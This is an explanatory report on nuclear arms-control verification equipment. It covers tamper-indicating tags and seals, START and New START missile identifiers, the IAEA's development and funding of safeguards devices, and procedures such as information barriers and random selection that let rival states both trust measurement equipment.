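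The challenges have to arrive about every minute so that the host has no time to remove something and put it back. Ten years of monitoring would therefore require about 5.3 million challenges. The apparatus takes 0.4 seconds for each, so preparing the list on the first visit would take 24 days. Tobisch and colleagues suggested mixing in random challenges that the inspecting party cannot check, which the host could not tell from real ones. With one real challenge an hour, the inspector could prepare the ten-year list in about ten hours.

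Over four weeks, changes in temperature and humidity altered the responses much less than changing the challenge did. Moving one drum by about a millimeter produced a difference more than three standard deviations above the average for an undisturbed room, and moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

The host could try to answer challenges without using the real room, by recording or simulating its responses. It could not record every response, because even if each mirror had only eight usefully different positions, there would be about 10^18 challenges. The team estimated that a full simulation of the container would have about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times more than the largest supercomputer simulations at the time, and the host would have only seconds to run it.

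Machine learning is a more serious threat. The team's best neural network could not predict the responses of 16 to 20 mirrors well enough after about a million examples. The team extrapolated that the network would succeed against 20 mirrors after about 11 million examples, which the host could collect in eight weeks. The prototype would therefore be insecure long before a ten-year treaty ended. The team's estimates for 16 and 20 mirrors suggest that about 42 would be enough to withstand ten years of continuous collection, but this figure is extrapolated from only two points and assumes that learning software doesn't improve.

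The method needs no secret keys or tamper-resistant sensors at the site, but it works only if nothing in the room moves. If staff enter to maintain a warhead or repair a motor, an inspector has to return and prepare a new list.

### Ageing and deliberate copies

The ten days of the server test and the four weeks in the container are much shorter than the life of a treaty. Suppose that dirt, scratches and yellowing resin reduce a reflective particle tag's score by a tenth of its value each year. A tag that starts at 45% would stay above a 5% threshold for about 20 years. One that starts at 7.9%, the lowest genuine score in the non-contact test, would fall below it in the fifth year.

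The inspecting party could lower the threshold over time or take new reference pictures at each visit. Either would help with gradual wear but could also help a host that altered the tag a little at a time. Staat and colleagues proposed gradually renewing their radio reference for the same reason and warned that the attacks this allows would need to be studied first.

Smartt and colleagues wrote that the reflective particle tag had proven resistant to copying and stable through years of use, but they gave no figures for either claim. The published scores come from comparing tags with other tags that Sandia made in the ordinary way. A state trying to copy a tag could spend years and the several million dollars that Tolk imagined. An independent team with similar resources could be given a tag, a reader and a year to make copies. The copies' scores would show whether a threshold of 5% is far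 too low or needlessly strict.

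## Tags for missiles, from START to New START

American laboratories once had well-funded teams try to copy and remove each other's tags. Between 1986 and 1992 the US government spent about $30 million developing tags for START. The treaty and its successor, New START, instead used serial numbers that each country put on its own missiles.

### One laboratory builds, another attacks

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles, so any such missile an inspector found was a violation. START only limited the number of missiles. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) explained that inspectors therefore needed a way to tell allowed missiles from extra ones.

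Sandia started work on a tag for rocket motors in the mid-1980s and developed the reflective particle tag. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller 2006), a set of slides by a former manager of the program, reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory secretly defeated the first version for the Pentagon's Joint Staff around 1988 or 1989. In 1989 the US government was demonstrating the tag to the Soviet delegation.

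Fuller thought that embarrassment over this defeat was one reason the program then received so much money. Seven laboratories joined a committee that chose one of them to develop an idea and another to attack it. They initially concluded that no commercial device was secure enough. They assumed that the host knew exactly how the tag worked, had an unlimited budget, and could work on it with no inspectors present. A tag passed only if the attackers could neither copy it nor remove it without damaging the missile.

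| Device | Builder | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reflective particle tag | Sandia | Livermore | Defeated |
| Improved reflective particle tag | Sandia | Livermore | Accepted |
| Ultrasonic tag | Pacific Northwest | Argonne | Accepted |
| Python fiber-optic seal | Sandia | Idaho | Still in development |
| Plastic casts of a surface, read with an electron microscope | Argonne | Los Alamos | Not robust enough outdoors |
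| Tamper-evident tape | Pacific Northwest | Livermore | Still in development |

These attackers resembled a treaty host more closely than Johnston's team did, because they had the resources of nuclear weapons laboratories. But officials classified much of the work, especially the successful attacks, and Fuller did not say how many attempts each tag survived. The program also had few formal criteria at first. The laboratories judged resistance to tampering subjectively and only later agreed on rough measures.

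### From the laboratory to the field

In September 1989 the Defense Nuclear Agency hired the company BDM, where Hill and colleagues worked, to help turn the laboratories' prototypes into equipment that inspectors could use. The contract's ceiling grew from $3.9 million to $11 million.

BDM helped Sandia produce ten reading systems for the reflective particle tag and tested them in realistic conditions in November 1990. Sandia then made the tag easier to apply, quicker to harden and more resistant to tampering. The new version performed better in a second test in April 1992. The agency stored the ten systems, which Hill and colleagues considered suitable for field use with minor changes.

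The ultrasonic tag, which relies on echoes from inside a rocket-motor casing, was less ready. In BDM's tests, false matches between different samples were very rare, but the system rejected genuine samples too often because small errors in positioning the scanner changed the echoes. Nobody knew how stable the echoes would be over the years. Fuller recalled that the Department of Defense prepared both tags for deployment. Hill and colleagues, writing soon after the tests, reported that Pacific Northwest had recommended shelving the ultrasonic tag and that the agency never developed a field version. Their account is probably more reliable on this point.

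Other designs failed for ordinary engineering reasons. Idaho's tag contained diodes that returned a distinctive signal when a reader aimed microwaves at them, but the signal changed so much with temperature that software could not reliably match it. Livermore's STAR seal used light leaking between glass fibers as its fingerprint. Faulty connectors kept BDM from taking enough readings to show whether the fingerprint was unique or repeatable.

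Sandia's Python seal had a loop of 64 plastic fibers ending in a clear plastic block. Its two fingerprints were a pattern of cut fibers, like the COBRA's, and reflective particles in the block. BDM judged that the Python would outperform STAR in eight of the ten categories in which they differed. Sandia had not yet built a working Python, so BDM was comparing Sandia's description of the Python with a STAR prototype that had already had problems. Fuller called the Python a predecessor of the COBRA, but Hill and colleagues mentioned the COBRA as an existing seal. Fuller may have meant the later COBRA V, which has the same two kinds of fingerprint.

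BDM also designed two loop seals. Idaho's attackers had not managed to open the first undetected by the time Hill and colleagues wrote their summary. BDM checked the second with an instrument that sends light pulses down the fiber and locates any splice from its reflection, so an inspector would not need to see or touch the whole loop. This is useful when part of the loop runs behind a missile. The agency stored this equipment too.

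### Why START used serial numbers

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START on July 31, 1991. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number that the host applies using its own technology. Inspectors had the right to read the number, but not to attach a tag or test whether the number was original.

The public record does not explain this choice. An official US analysis of the annex, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the numbers in detail but gives no reason for leaving out the tags. Fuller wrote that the government sacrificed them in the last stage of the negotiations. He thought it plausible that one or both countries found them too complicated or intrusive, or that the decision was a matter of political expediency in Washington. This was conjecture, since he said he had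 not known the government's overall strategy.

Some evidence supports the idea that the tags were too intrusive. Soviet negotiators refused to open the launch canisters of existing missiles even to read the numbers inside, calling it an unacceptable burden, so they were unlikely to have accepted inspectors gluing a tag to the motor. A tag on the outside of the canister would have avoided this problem, but it would have identified the canister rather than the missile. In August 1991, BDM similarly concluded that tagging large numbers of weapons in operational units under the parallel treaty on conventional forces in Europe was impractical and probably non-negotiable.

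Hosts might also have feared that a tag or its reader concealed something else, such as a listening device. START's rules for equipment at monitored missile factories let the host impound anything it believed could perform functions unrelated to monitoring. The American designers had accepted a ban on hidden features. But Fuller did not mention this fear as a reason for dropping the tags, and the factory rules do not show that it was one.

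Timing probably mattered too. The improved reflective particle tag did not have its field test until nine months after the signing, so negotiators who wanted to use it would have had to wait or write rules for equipment that was still changing. Both countries, however, already stamped serial numbers on their missiles.

### How the identifiers worked

Under START, only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers carried identifying numbers. These missiles were the hardest to count, because a truck or train could move them between inspections. Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed had the number on the launch canister. Missiles that left the factory later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the host country had to declare which numbers belonged together. A missile kept without a canister had its number on the first stage.

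The host had to supply the identifying number of each existing missile within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and that of each new missile within five days of production. It could not change the numbers afterward. The inspecting party added them to its list of missiles and locations, and inspectors checked the numbers they read against that list. At a monitored factory, resident monitors also read the number on each canister as it left.

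The host's escort chose where inspectors stood to read a number, but they had to be able to read it accurately from there. If the original number was out of sight, the host had to repeat it somewhere visible. When a missile was in a canister, inspectors could read the number on its first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or when the host took the missile out to destroy it. Soviet negotiators said that their identifiers might be part of a longer number, in which case they would cover the rest.

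START expired in December 2009, and New START took effect in February 2011. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* extended identifiers to all intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The identifying number went on a missile's first stage, with a copy on its canister or container. A deployed missile had another copy on or near its launcher, so inspectors could read the number without lifting the missile out of its silo.

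Inspectors could not read every missile's number, however. At a base with deployed missiles, they read the number of the one missile they had chosen for a warhead count and the numbers of any missiles in storage there. If a base had 50 loaded silos, for example, they did not read the numbers of the other 49 missiles on that visit.

Under New START, the United States no longer had resident monitors at the Votkinsk plant, where Russia built its mobile missiles. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant so that American satellites could watch for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, and the two countries exchanged over 1,700 notifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms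 Control*.

### Finding one missile too many

Imagine a host that declares ten missiles, numbers 101 to 105 at its northern base and 106 to 110 at its southern base. It secretly builds an eleventh. What an inspector at the northern base finds depends on how the host numbers and places the extra missile:

| What the host does | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Numbers it 111 and keeps it at the northern base | A number that is not on the list |
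| Copies number 103 and keeps both missiles at the northern base | The same number twice |
| Copies number 108 and keeps the copy at the northern base | A number that belongs at the southern base |
| Copies number 103 and hides one of the two missiles in an undeclared shed | Numbers 101 to 105, as declared |

A new number or a visible duplicate exposes the extra missile at once. The copy of 108 is less conclusive, because the host can claim that it has just moved the missile from the southern base and not yet reported the move. Finding another 108 at that base would show that the host has two missiles with the same number, but if the host has removed the second missile in time, inspectors will find an empty place, which is consistent with its claim.

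A missing number can also reveal a violation. If monitors record missile number 112 leaving the factory, it must later appear at a declared site or on the list of destroyed missiles. If it doesn't, the host has to explain where the missile went.

A tag that the host could not copy would be more useful when inspectors see only one of two missiles that should not both exist. Suppose they have a 10% chance of seeing the extra missile at the northern base, and then a 30% chance of reaching the southern base before the host hides the original 108. With serial numbers, the chance of proving the violation is

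0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

If the host could not copy the tag, the extra missile would be untagged and inspectors would need to see it only once, so the chance of detecting it would be 10%.

Neither method helps if the extra missile never leaves its undeclared shed. Inspectors who visit only declared bases have no chance of finding it there, however many visits they make. The host can reduce this advantage if it needs the bases itself. Suppose the missile has to spend 18 days a year, about 5% of its time, at a declared base for repairs, and inspectors make two surprise visits to that base each year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one visit coincides with the missile's presence is

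1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The host would still escape if the missile carried number 103 and the real 103 was out of sight that day.

### The end of New START

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In early 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia barred inspections of its sites in August 2022, saying sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped supplying the data that kept the list of identifiers current. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

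New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement in force. By then inspectors had not read an identifier for almost six years. If a new treaty revives the system, inspectors could check the numbers they find against the old list, but they would need a new declaration to account for missiles that either country has built, moved or destroyed since.

### A tag that stays off the weapon

A later treaty might limit warheads as well as missiles. Attaching a tag to a warhead raises safety concerns, and tracking a tag from site to site could reveal how the host moves its weapons. In the early 1990s, Sandia proposed a "buddy tag" that never touches the weapon. It would show that the host owns an allowed item, much as a ticket shows that its holder has paid for a seat.

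DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, adapted this idea to warheads in storage. A typical inspection would work as follows:

1. When the treaty begins, the inspecting party gives the host one tag for each declared warhead.
2. The host keeps as many tags at each site as it has warheads there. If it moves a warhead to another site, it sends a tag along, but any tag will do.
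3. The inspecting party announces which site it will inspect. No warheads or tags may enter or leave from then on.
4. The host switches on the tags at the site within a fixed time.
5. Inspectors arrive a day or two later. They check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it has not moved since the host switched it on.
6. They count the warheads by eye and compare the total with the number of tags.

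Suppose the host has 50 tags but 60 warheads, 30 at each of two sites. If it splits the tags evenly, each site is five tags short. If it puts 30 tags at one site and 20 at the other, a random inspection has a 50% chance of picking the site with the shortage, and four inspections have a 94% chance of picking it at least once. With 20 sites and a shortage at only one, four inspections have about a 19% chance of exposing it.

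The time limit for switching on the tags matters because a tag does not record movement while it is off. If the host has 30 minutes, a truck traveling at 80 km an hour could bring a tag from a site 40 km away, and a helicopter could bring one from much farther. The method also needs someone to watch the site's perimeter between the announcement and the inspection. Otherwise the host could remove the extra warheads, which are much easier to hide than missiles. DeLand and colleagues did not work out how to provide this monitoring.

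DeLand and colleagues acknowledged that the host could put mock-ups in the storage hall and hide the real warheads elsewhere. An inspector could seal the containers or measure the radiation from a random sample, but either would make the inspection more intrusive. Critics also asked what the tags added to an ordinary declaration, and the group replied that tags provide evidence about the total stockpile, not just the site under inspection. Tags might even work without a declaration of where the warheads are.

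### The Sandia–Princeton prototype

*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (Glaser, 2021) reports that the project cost $150,000. Princeton's team built the electronics around a motion sensor and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A yellow light shows that the tag has not moved but has been on for less than the required 24 or 48 hours. A green light replaces it when that time is up, or a red one if the tag detects a forbidden movement. Sandia made an aluminum enclosure with openings for a seal such as the COBRA, and planned to identify each tag with a patch of reflective particles.

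Detecting movement was the hardest part. The team wanted the tag to report any movement of more than a meter and ignore anything under 75 cm, limits that DeLand and colleagues described as arbitrary. The sensor measures acceleration, so software has to calculate distance from it, and a small constant error grows with the square of time:

distance = ½ × acceleration × time².

The smallest change the sensor can register is about two millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. An error of that size would look like a movement of one meter after just over five minutes, and of about 73 km after a day. Princeton's team therefore also tried a method that does not calculate distance. The software filters out fast vibrations and looks for patterns in the remaining readings that suggest somebody is moving the tag.

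The team tested this method against a recording of industrial noise. Glaser called the tests initial and wrote that the team still had to try slower vibrations and find the smallest acceleration the tag could detect. Neither source gives a rate of missed movements or false alarms.

Three experts reviewed the design, including the lead engineer of the original buddy tag. They warned that a host might move the tag a little, rotate it and move it again, so that the measured movements canceled out. The software would therefore also have to track rotation. One suggestion was to use a satellite navigation receiver, which costs less than $20 and is accurate enough to show that a tag has not come from another site. But a receiver may get no signal inside a bunker, and a host could transmit a false one.

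The prototype's battery lasted just over a day, while the design goal was ten years. Switching the tag on only for inspections would save most of the power and also reassure the host that it records nothing in between. The tag is also expensive, because the motion sensor and the enclosure each cost several thousand dollars. At $6,000 for the pair, 5,000 tags would cost $30 million, as much as the whole START tag program, before adjusting for inflation.

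The experts thought the buddy tag depended completely on its enclosure and unique identifier, because a host that could copy a tag or get inside one could make up any shortage of tags. No red team had attacked the prototype when DeLand and colleagues wrote. They recommended a vulnerability assessment and a live exercise with several tags.

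## Who designs, buys and owns safeguards equipment

The START tags came from one country's laboratories, and inspectors never used them in the other country. The IAEA has to find equipment that many states will accept. It develops much of this equipment with money, staff and test sites from governments, including some whose facilities it inspects.

### From a call for ideas to a working seal

The Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) was one of at least three candidates to replace the metal cap seal. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) listed a glass seal in testing and a ceramic one still under development. Both have bodies that break into fragments when somebody tampers with them.

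In 2020, the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* invited individuals and companies to submit written proposals by July 27. The agency wanted to know whether an inspector could authenticate a seal on the spot without breaking it, and whether new materials could make tampering more obvious. It published technical requirements and said it would evaluate the proposals and might then request prototypes.

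The IAEA ended up designing the seal itself. When it demonstrated the FVPS at its 2022 General Conference, it credited an internal design and development project and named no outside company or laboratory. Enders and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that development was still under way, were all IAEA staff. The work took 12 months from concept to authorized seal, so the staff probably chose the final concept after the deadline for outside proposals. The agency did not say in its announcement whether any of those proposals influenced the design.

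Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA adopted the seal after prototyping and testing, but the agency's announcement gave no test results. White and colleagues published detailed false-alarm figures for Sandia's Puck, which the IAEA did not adopt, so outsiders know more about Puck's failures than about those of the adopted seal.

New equipment goes through several stages before inspectors can use it routinely. According to an older article in Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA checks whether a device meets its specification, works reliably, survives transport and is practical for inspectors to use in a nuclear facility. A device can also receive provisional authorization, as the laser curtain did at Atucha-1 while tests continued elsewhere.

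### The vulnerability assessment

A sealing system must also pass a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) warns that a negative result can waste years of work and large investments by member states, or keep a seal out of service altogether. Everyone involved has more reason to hope for a pass when the assessment comes late, because more work and money are at risk.

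Assessing the design early reduces this pressure. If a project costs €1 million a year for five years and the seal has an unfixable flaw, finding it after the first year saves €4 million. The finished seal still needs its own assessment, because a manufacturer or programmer can introduce weaknesses that were not in the design.

The results of these independent assessments are not public, for good reason, since a detailed report on a seal's weaknesses would help a host defeat it. But outsiders cannot tell how long the assessors worked, what they found, or whether the agency corrected it, nor can they compare the FVPS with the seals that Johnston's team defeated. The agency could disclose some details without describing any attack, such as the number of assessors, the time they had, and the number of designs they rejected.

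Anyone can read the IAEA's development plans and the list of governments that support them, but proposals for individual projects and governments' decisions on them are in a restricted database. An outsider can therefore see that the agency wants a new type of seal, but not which governments declined to help build it.

### Member State Support Programmes

The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new equipment depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Governments make many of these contributions through Member State Support Programmes, which provide money, experts, equipment, research or access to facilities. In January 2026 the IAEA listed 24 programs, run by 23 states and the European Commission. The United States, Russia and China have programs, as do states without nuclear weapons, such as Germany, Japan and Argentina.

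The IAEA put the unfunded part of its verification work at €69.1 million for 2022 and 2023, up from €45.7 million for 2018 and 2019. These figures cover much more than seals and cameras, but they exclude help that is hard to price, such as a power plant letting the agency test an instrument there.

A project begins when IAEA staff write a proposal and the agency sends it to the support programs. If one accepts, the agency and the program each appoint an officer to oversee the work. The two officers agree on a plan and review progress, and at the end the IAEA's officer reports how the agency is using the results. The agency defines the problem, but it may have to wait for a solution if no government wants to pay for one.

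The arrangement is decades old. Sonnier recounts in *Spent fuel shipping cask sealing concepts* that the IAEA asked the US program in late 1985 to study how inspectors could seal casks for transporting spent fuel. The program gave the job to Sandia, whose staff examined casks and talked to two American manufacturers.

The IAEA's plans for 2022 and 2023 divided the work on several devices between the agency and outsiders:

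| Device | Outside contribution | The IAEA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Radar sensor for rooms and cabinets | Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US would take part in joint tests and build a test system | Build its own version |
| Tamper detection for optical fiber | Los Alamos would provide expertise and a place to test | Continue development |
| Laser curtain | The European Commission's research center helped to develop it, and Argentina would host tests of new scanners | Do any further development |
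| Scanner for nuclear waste | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US would improve the analysis software | Test and authorize the scanner |

The first two plans depended on good test results, and the radar sensor also had to pass a vulnerability review.

Rivals of the United States contribute too. At the Balakovo power plant, Russia gave the IAEA access to 12 spent fuel assemblies to test an instrument that makes cross-sectional images of them. The images were clear enough to count all 312 fuel rods in an assembly. Such tests help the agency, but the host country may also learn what the instrument can and cannot detect.

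### Dependence on suppliers

The IAEA may have to wait years for outside expertise. It received the waste scanner in 2016 or 2017 but lacked the capacity to write the software that turns the measurements into a reliable image, and inspectors still could not use the scanner in early 2022. The IAEA also had little experience with the neutron generators it wanted for checking fresh fuel. It bought one from Starfire Industries in 2019 and received it in 2021.

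Buying commercial products can help, particularly if several companies make them. After evaluating a gamma-ray detector made by H3D, the IAEA bought 67 of them under a standing purchase agreement. But during the pandemic, the agency had trouble getting rechargeable batteries and storage media for its cameras, and planned to keep more in stock.

Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in 2026 that "sustained, predictable external support is not optional". The IAEA wants more donors and is exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. This would make the agency less dependent on a few governments. But a company that builds or operates nuclear facilities has an interest in how inspectors monitor them, so the agency would have to be careful about what such a donor could influence.

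### What a supplier knows

A state that receives inspectors may suspect that a foreign laboratory has left a hidden function in the equipment it supplies, or has told its own government about a weakness. Other states may worry when the supplier is itself under inspection. Argentina, for example, hosts tests of the laser curtain at a reactor site where the IAEA uses it. The operator has to cooperate because the curtain must work around cranes and casks, but the tests could also show the operator where the curtain works badly.

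The IAEA can limit how a supplier could use its knowledge of the equipment. Under the plan for the radar sensor, Brookhaven would build a test system and the agency would build the one for inspections, so the laboratory would know the general design but would not have handled the final equipment. The agency also signs the software it deploys so that its staff can check whether a program is genuine, and it scans its own code for security flaws.

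Cryptographic keys provide stronger protection for cameras and electronic seals. If the IAEA installs new keys after delivery and the supplier never receives them, the supplier cannot forge a signed picture just by knowing how the camera works. The agency must also make sure the supplier has not built in a way to copy the keys.

A metal or plastic seal has no such key. Its security depends on how hard its parts are to copy or repair, so knowledge of the manufacturing process is more useful to an attacker. This favors designing the FVPS inside the agency, although whoever makes the parts will still know something about them. In-house design also makes an outside assessment more important, because designers tend to overlook weaknesses in their own work.

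If the IAEA owns a device, it can take it apart, replace its components or destroy a sample to look for hidden changes, without asking the supplier. But when it sends a device back for repair, it temporarily loses control of the device and has to check it again on its return.

### Sharing equipment with Euratom and operators

Euratom inspects many of the same European facilities as the IAEA. Under joint use, the two organizations share cameras and seals, but each must be able to reach its own conclusion from the data. Sharing costs less and takes up less space than installing separate sets, and staff have less equipment to service in radioactive areas.

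Two inspectorates can share a digital camera fairly easily, because it can send both of them identical signed copies of each picture. They check the signature with a public key, so neither can forge a picture. If they shared a secret key instead, either could forge one. They also have to agree on who may open the housing and change the settings, and both should receive a record whenever somebody does.

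Equipment that belongs to the facility operator needs more care. For example, inspectors may want readings from the operator's scale for weighing uranium cylinders. If they took the weight from the operator's computer, the operator could change it first. It is safer to split the signal at the scale, inside an enclosure that inspectors have sealed, and send one branch to each party. The inspectors' equipment should only receive data, so that it cannot disturb production. Inspectors also need to test the scale with weights they trust, because a false signal from the scale would reach both parties.

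Sharing a sensor reduces the value of having two inspectorates. Suppose that a camera fails to record 5% of cask movements, and that each inspectorate overlooks 10% of the movements in the pictures. If they share the camera but review the pictures independently, the chance that both miss a movement is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² ≈ 6%.

It would be about 2% with separate cameras and independent reviews, and 14.5% if they shared the camera and used software that made the same mistakes for both.

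Euratom and the IAEA have also moved toward shared software. Finch and colleagues reported that Euratom had long used a program called iRAP to review monitoring data, and that the two organizations had agreed to develop it together. Each can keep some independence by retaining the original data and checking a sample of it by another method.

### Casks that operators seal and open

Sweden plans to enclose its spent fuel in canisters at an encapsulation plant, move the canisters in transport casks to a deep repository, and bury them there. Nobody can measure the fuel again once it is underground, so continuity of knowledge has to last from the final measurement until burial.

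*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia study, projected that staff would attach and remove seals on these casks about once a day for several decades. If casks traveled on 200 days a year, for example, having an inspector at each end would take 400 inspector-days a year, nearly 3% of the days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2022.

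The IAEA already lets operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both. In Sweden this would still require an inspector at one of the two sites almost continuously. Sandia therefore considered seals that the operator could attach, check and remove with the IAEA's approval. Sandia stressed that they would have to be reliable because inspectors could not go back and check the buried canisters. It also suggested that the seals could save work elsewhere.

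Under current practice, an inspector handles each seal at least once. If the operator both attached and removed the seals, the IAEA would have to rely entirely on equipment to establish that staff had put the right seal on the right cask, closed it properly and opened the same cask at its destination. A dishonest operator might show the camera an identical cask while the real one was somewhere else. The camera's record would therefore have to link the seal to that particular cask, and the cask would have to stay under surveillance after the seal came off. An electronic seal could also send its log to the IAEA before the agency approved its removal.

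Finch and colleagues, an American and Swedish team, thought operators would almost certainly have to do both jobs. They suggested each cask might need two independent seals. If there were 8,000 shipments over 40 years and each seal had a 1% chance of failing on the way, about 80 shipments would arrive without a working seal if each cask had only one. Adding a second seal would reduce the expected number to less than one, provided the failures were independent, but inspectors would have about 160 failed seals to explain instead of 80.

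Neutron detectors, location tracking and cameras on the ship or truck could provide further evidence. Finch and colleagues noted that tracking raises security concerns, since anyone who obtained the data would know where the fuel was.

In *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent-Fuel Transportation Casks*, Smartt (2018) wrote that current cask designs cannot ensure a cask's integrity during shipment without additional containment and surveillance. She warned that seals on the outside might not be enough alone, but might be if combined with detectors or a way to check the canister. She also examined how designers could build places for seals into the casks, more than 30 years after the IAEA had asked the US program to study sealing them.

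Once the operator takes a canister out of its cask, the seal on the cask no longer identifies the canister. Engraving a number on the canister could encourage corrosion, which a repository has to avoid. Finch and colleagues described an alternative that uses ultrasound to read a pattern cut into the inside of the lid. A reading would take about five minutes, and scanners for both sites would cost an estimated €20,000. By 2018, researchers had demonstrated the method only in a laboratory.

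## Tests and exercises on equipment that rivals must both trust

Before a host lets inspectors measure a nuclear warhead, it must confirm that their equipment is safe and cannot record or leak the warhead's design, a step called certification. The inspecting party must confirm that the same equipment works as intended and that nobody has altered it, which is called authentication. Either step is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because whoever examines the equipment could also change it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observed in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties will typically want to be the last to have access to the equipment. A host with last access could make the equipment accept a dummy warhead, and an inspecting party with last access could hide a recorder inside.

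After the measurement, the equipment may contain secret data, so the host will not want the inspecting party to take it home and check it.

New START gave the host country a good deal of access to the inspecting party's equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the inspecting party had to send its equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections.

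### Information barriers

A host can allow a revealing measurement if inspectors see only the conclusion. An information barrier combines hardware, software and procedures to keep the raw data inside the equipment and display a simple result, such as a green or red light.

Some barriers check attributes, which are properties the parties have agreed on. The light might turn green if an item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Other barriers compare the item's radiation with a template, a recording from a reference warhead. Inspectors could pick the reference at random from deployed missiles, which would make it hard for the host to supply a fake. A template measurement can take minutes instead of hours, but the template is secret, so somebody has to store it securely.

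The barrier also hides the data that inspectors would use to spot a fault. A green light looks the same whether the equipment has measured plutonium or somebody has rigged the light. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) warned of a "hidden switch" that produces a false result only in response to a signal or a particular set of circumstances. Measuring a known source would not reveal the switch unless something triggered it during the test. Geelhood and colleagues wrote that if inspectors cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be cheaper to trust the host's word about the plutonium than its word about the equipment.

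### Who should supply the equipment

| Supplier | Strongest case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party | It knows the design and can keep identical copies at home | The host must examine the equipment before use and could alter it then |
| Host | It can be confident that nothing leaks | Inspectors have to find any hidden switch in equipment that the suspect built |
| Both, to a joint design | Both know what every part is for, and either can reject the design | The copy in the host's building may no longer match the design |
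| Third party | Neither rival built it | Both must trust the third party and its suppliers, and the host still has the equipment in its building |

The IAEA mostly supplies its own cameras and seals, while START relied on serial numbers that the host applied. Geelhood and colleagues wrote their guidelines for a harder case, a plutonium store at Mayak where Russia, the host, was to build the equipment that American inspectors would rely on. One device would check every canister entering the store for weapon-grade plutonium, and another would measure a sample of the canisters more thoroughly. Cameras, seals and radiation sensors would cover the time between inspections.

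Having the host supply the equipment is easier at civilian plants, where the measurements are less secret. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a system that lets inspectors split off a secure copy of an operator's data, for example from the scale that weighs uranium cylinders.

The host and the inspecting party want much the same equipment, which makes joint design more practical. MacArthur and colleagues listed the features both want as simple circuits, complete documentation, parts that both can inspect, and no unnecessary functions. The host cares more about what happens to secret data if the equipment fails, while the inspecting party cares more about tamper-indicating enclosures. Even with a good joint design, someone could still alter a finished copy of the equipment.

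### Random selection

Making several copies can give both parties the private examination they want. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that works as follows:

1. The parties design the equipment together and make several identical copies.
2. The host examines all the copies in private and certifies them.
3. The inspecting party chooses one copy at random for use and one or more to take home. The parties put the rest under joint seal as spares.
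4. The inspecting party takes its copies apart and compares them with the design.
5. The parties jointly test the copy they are going to use.
6. They measure the warhead with it.

The host has certified the copy that measures the warhead and never has to give that copy up. The inspecting party can examine the other copies for as long as it likes and destroy them if necessary.

If the host has altered k of N copies and the inspecting party examines m of them, the chance that all the altered copies escape examination is

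C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies from N. For ten copies and five examinations, C(10, 5) is 252. If the host has altered one copy, 126 of the 252 possible draws leave it out, so the inspecting party finds it half the time. If the host has altered five, only one draw in 252 misses them all.

Escaping examination is not enough for the host, because the inspecting party must also choose an altered copy for the measurement:

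| Copies altered | Examination finds nothing | Examination finds nothing and an altered copy is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The host does best by altering a single copy, but even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed.

These figures assume that the examiners recognize every alteration they see. If they might not, the host can do better by altering all ten copies in the same way. Checking more copies then doesn't help, just as checking more seals doesn't help when a host uses one method on all of them. If there is a 30% chance that the examination can reveal that kind of alteration, the host has a 70% chance of success. Altering every copy gives the host a better chance than altering one unless the examiners' chance of recognizing the alteration is above 90%.

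Random selection also works only if nobody alters or swaps a copy after the draw. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues noted that this is particularly hard to ensure for a large instrument deep inside the host's territory. The procedure therefore still depends on seals and tags. MacArthur and colleagues suggested building instruments from modules, such as a neutron detector made of six slabs, so that inspectors could take home one slab instead of a whole detector, though very small modules would be harder to keep track of.

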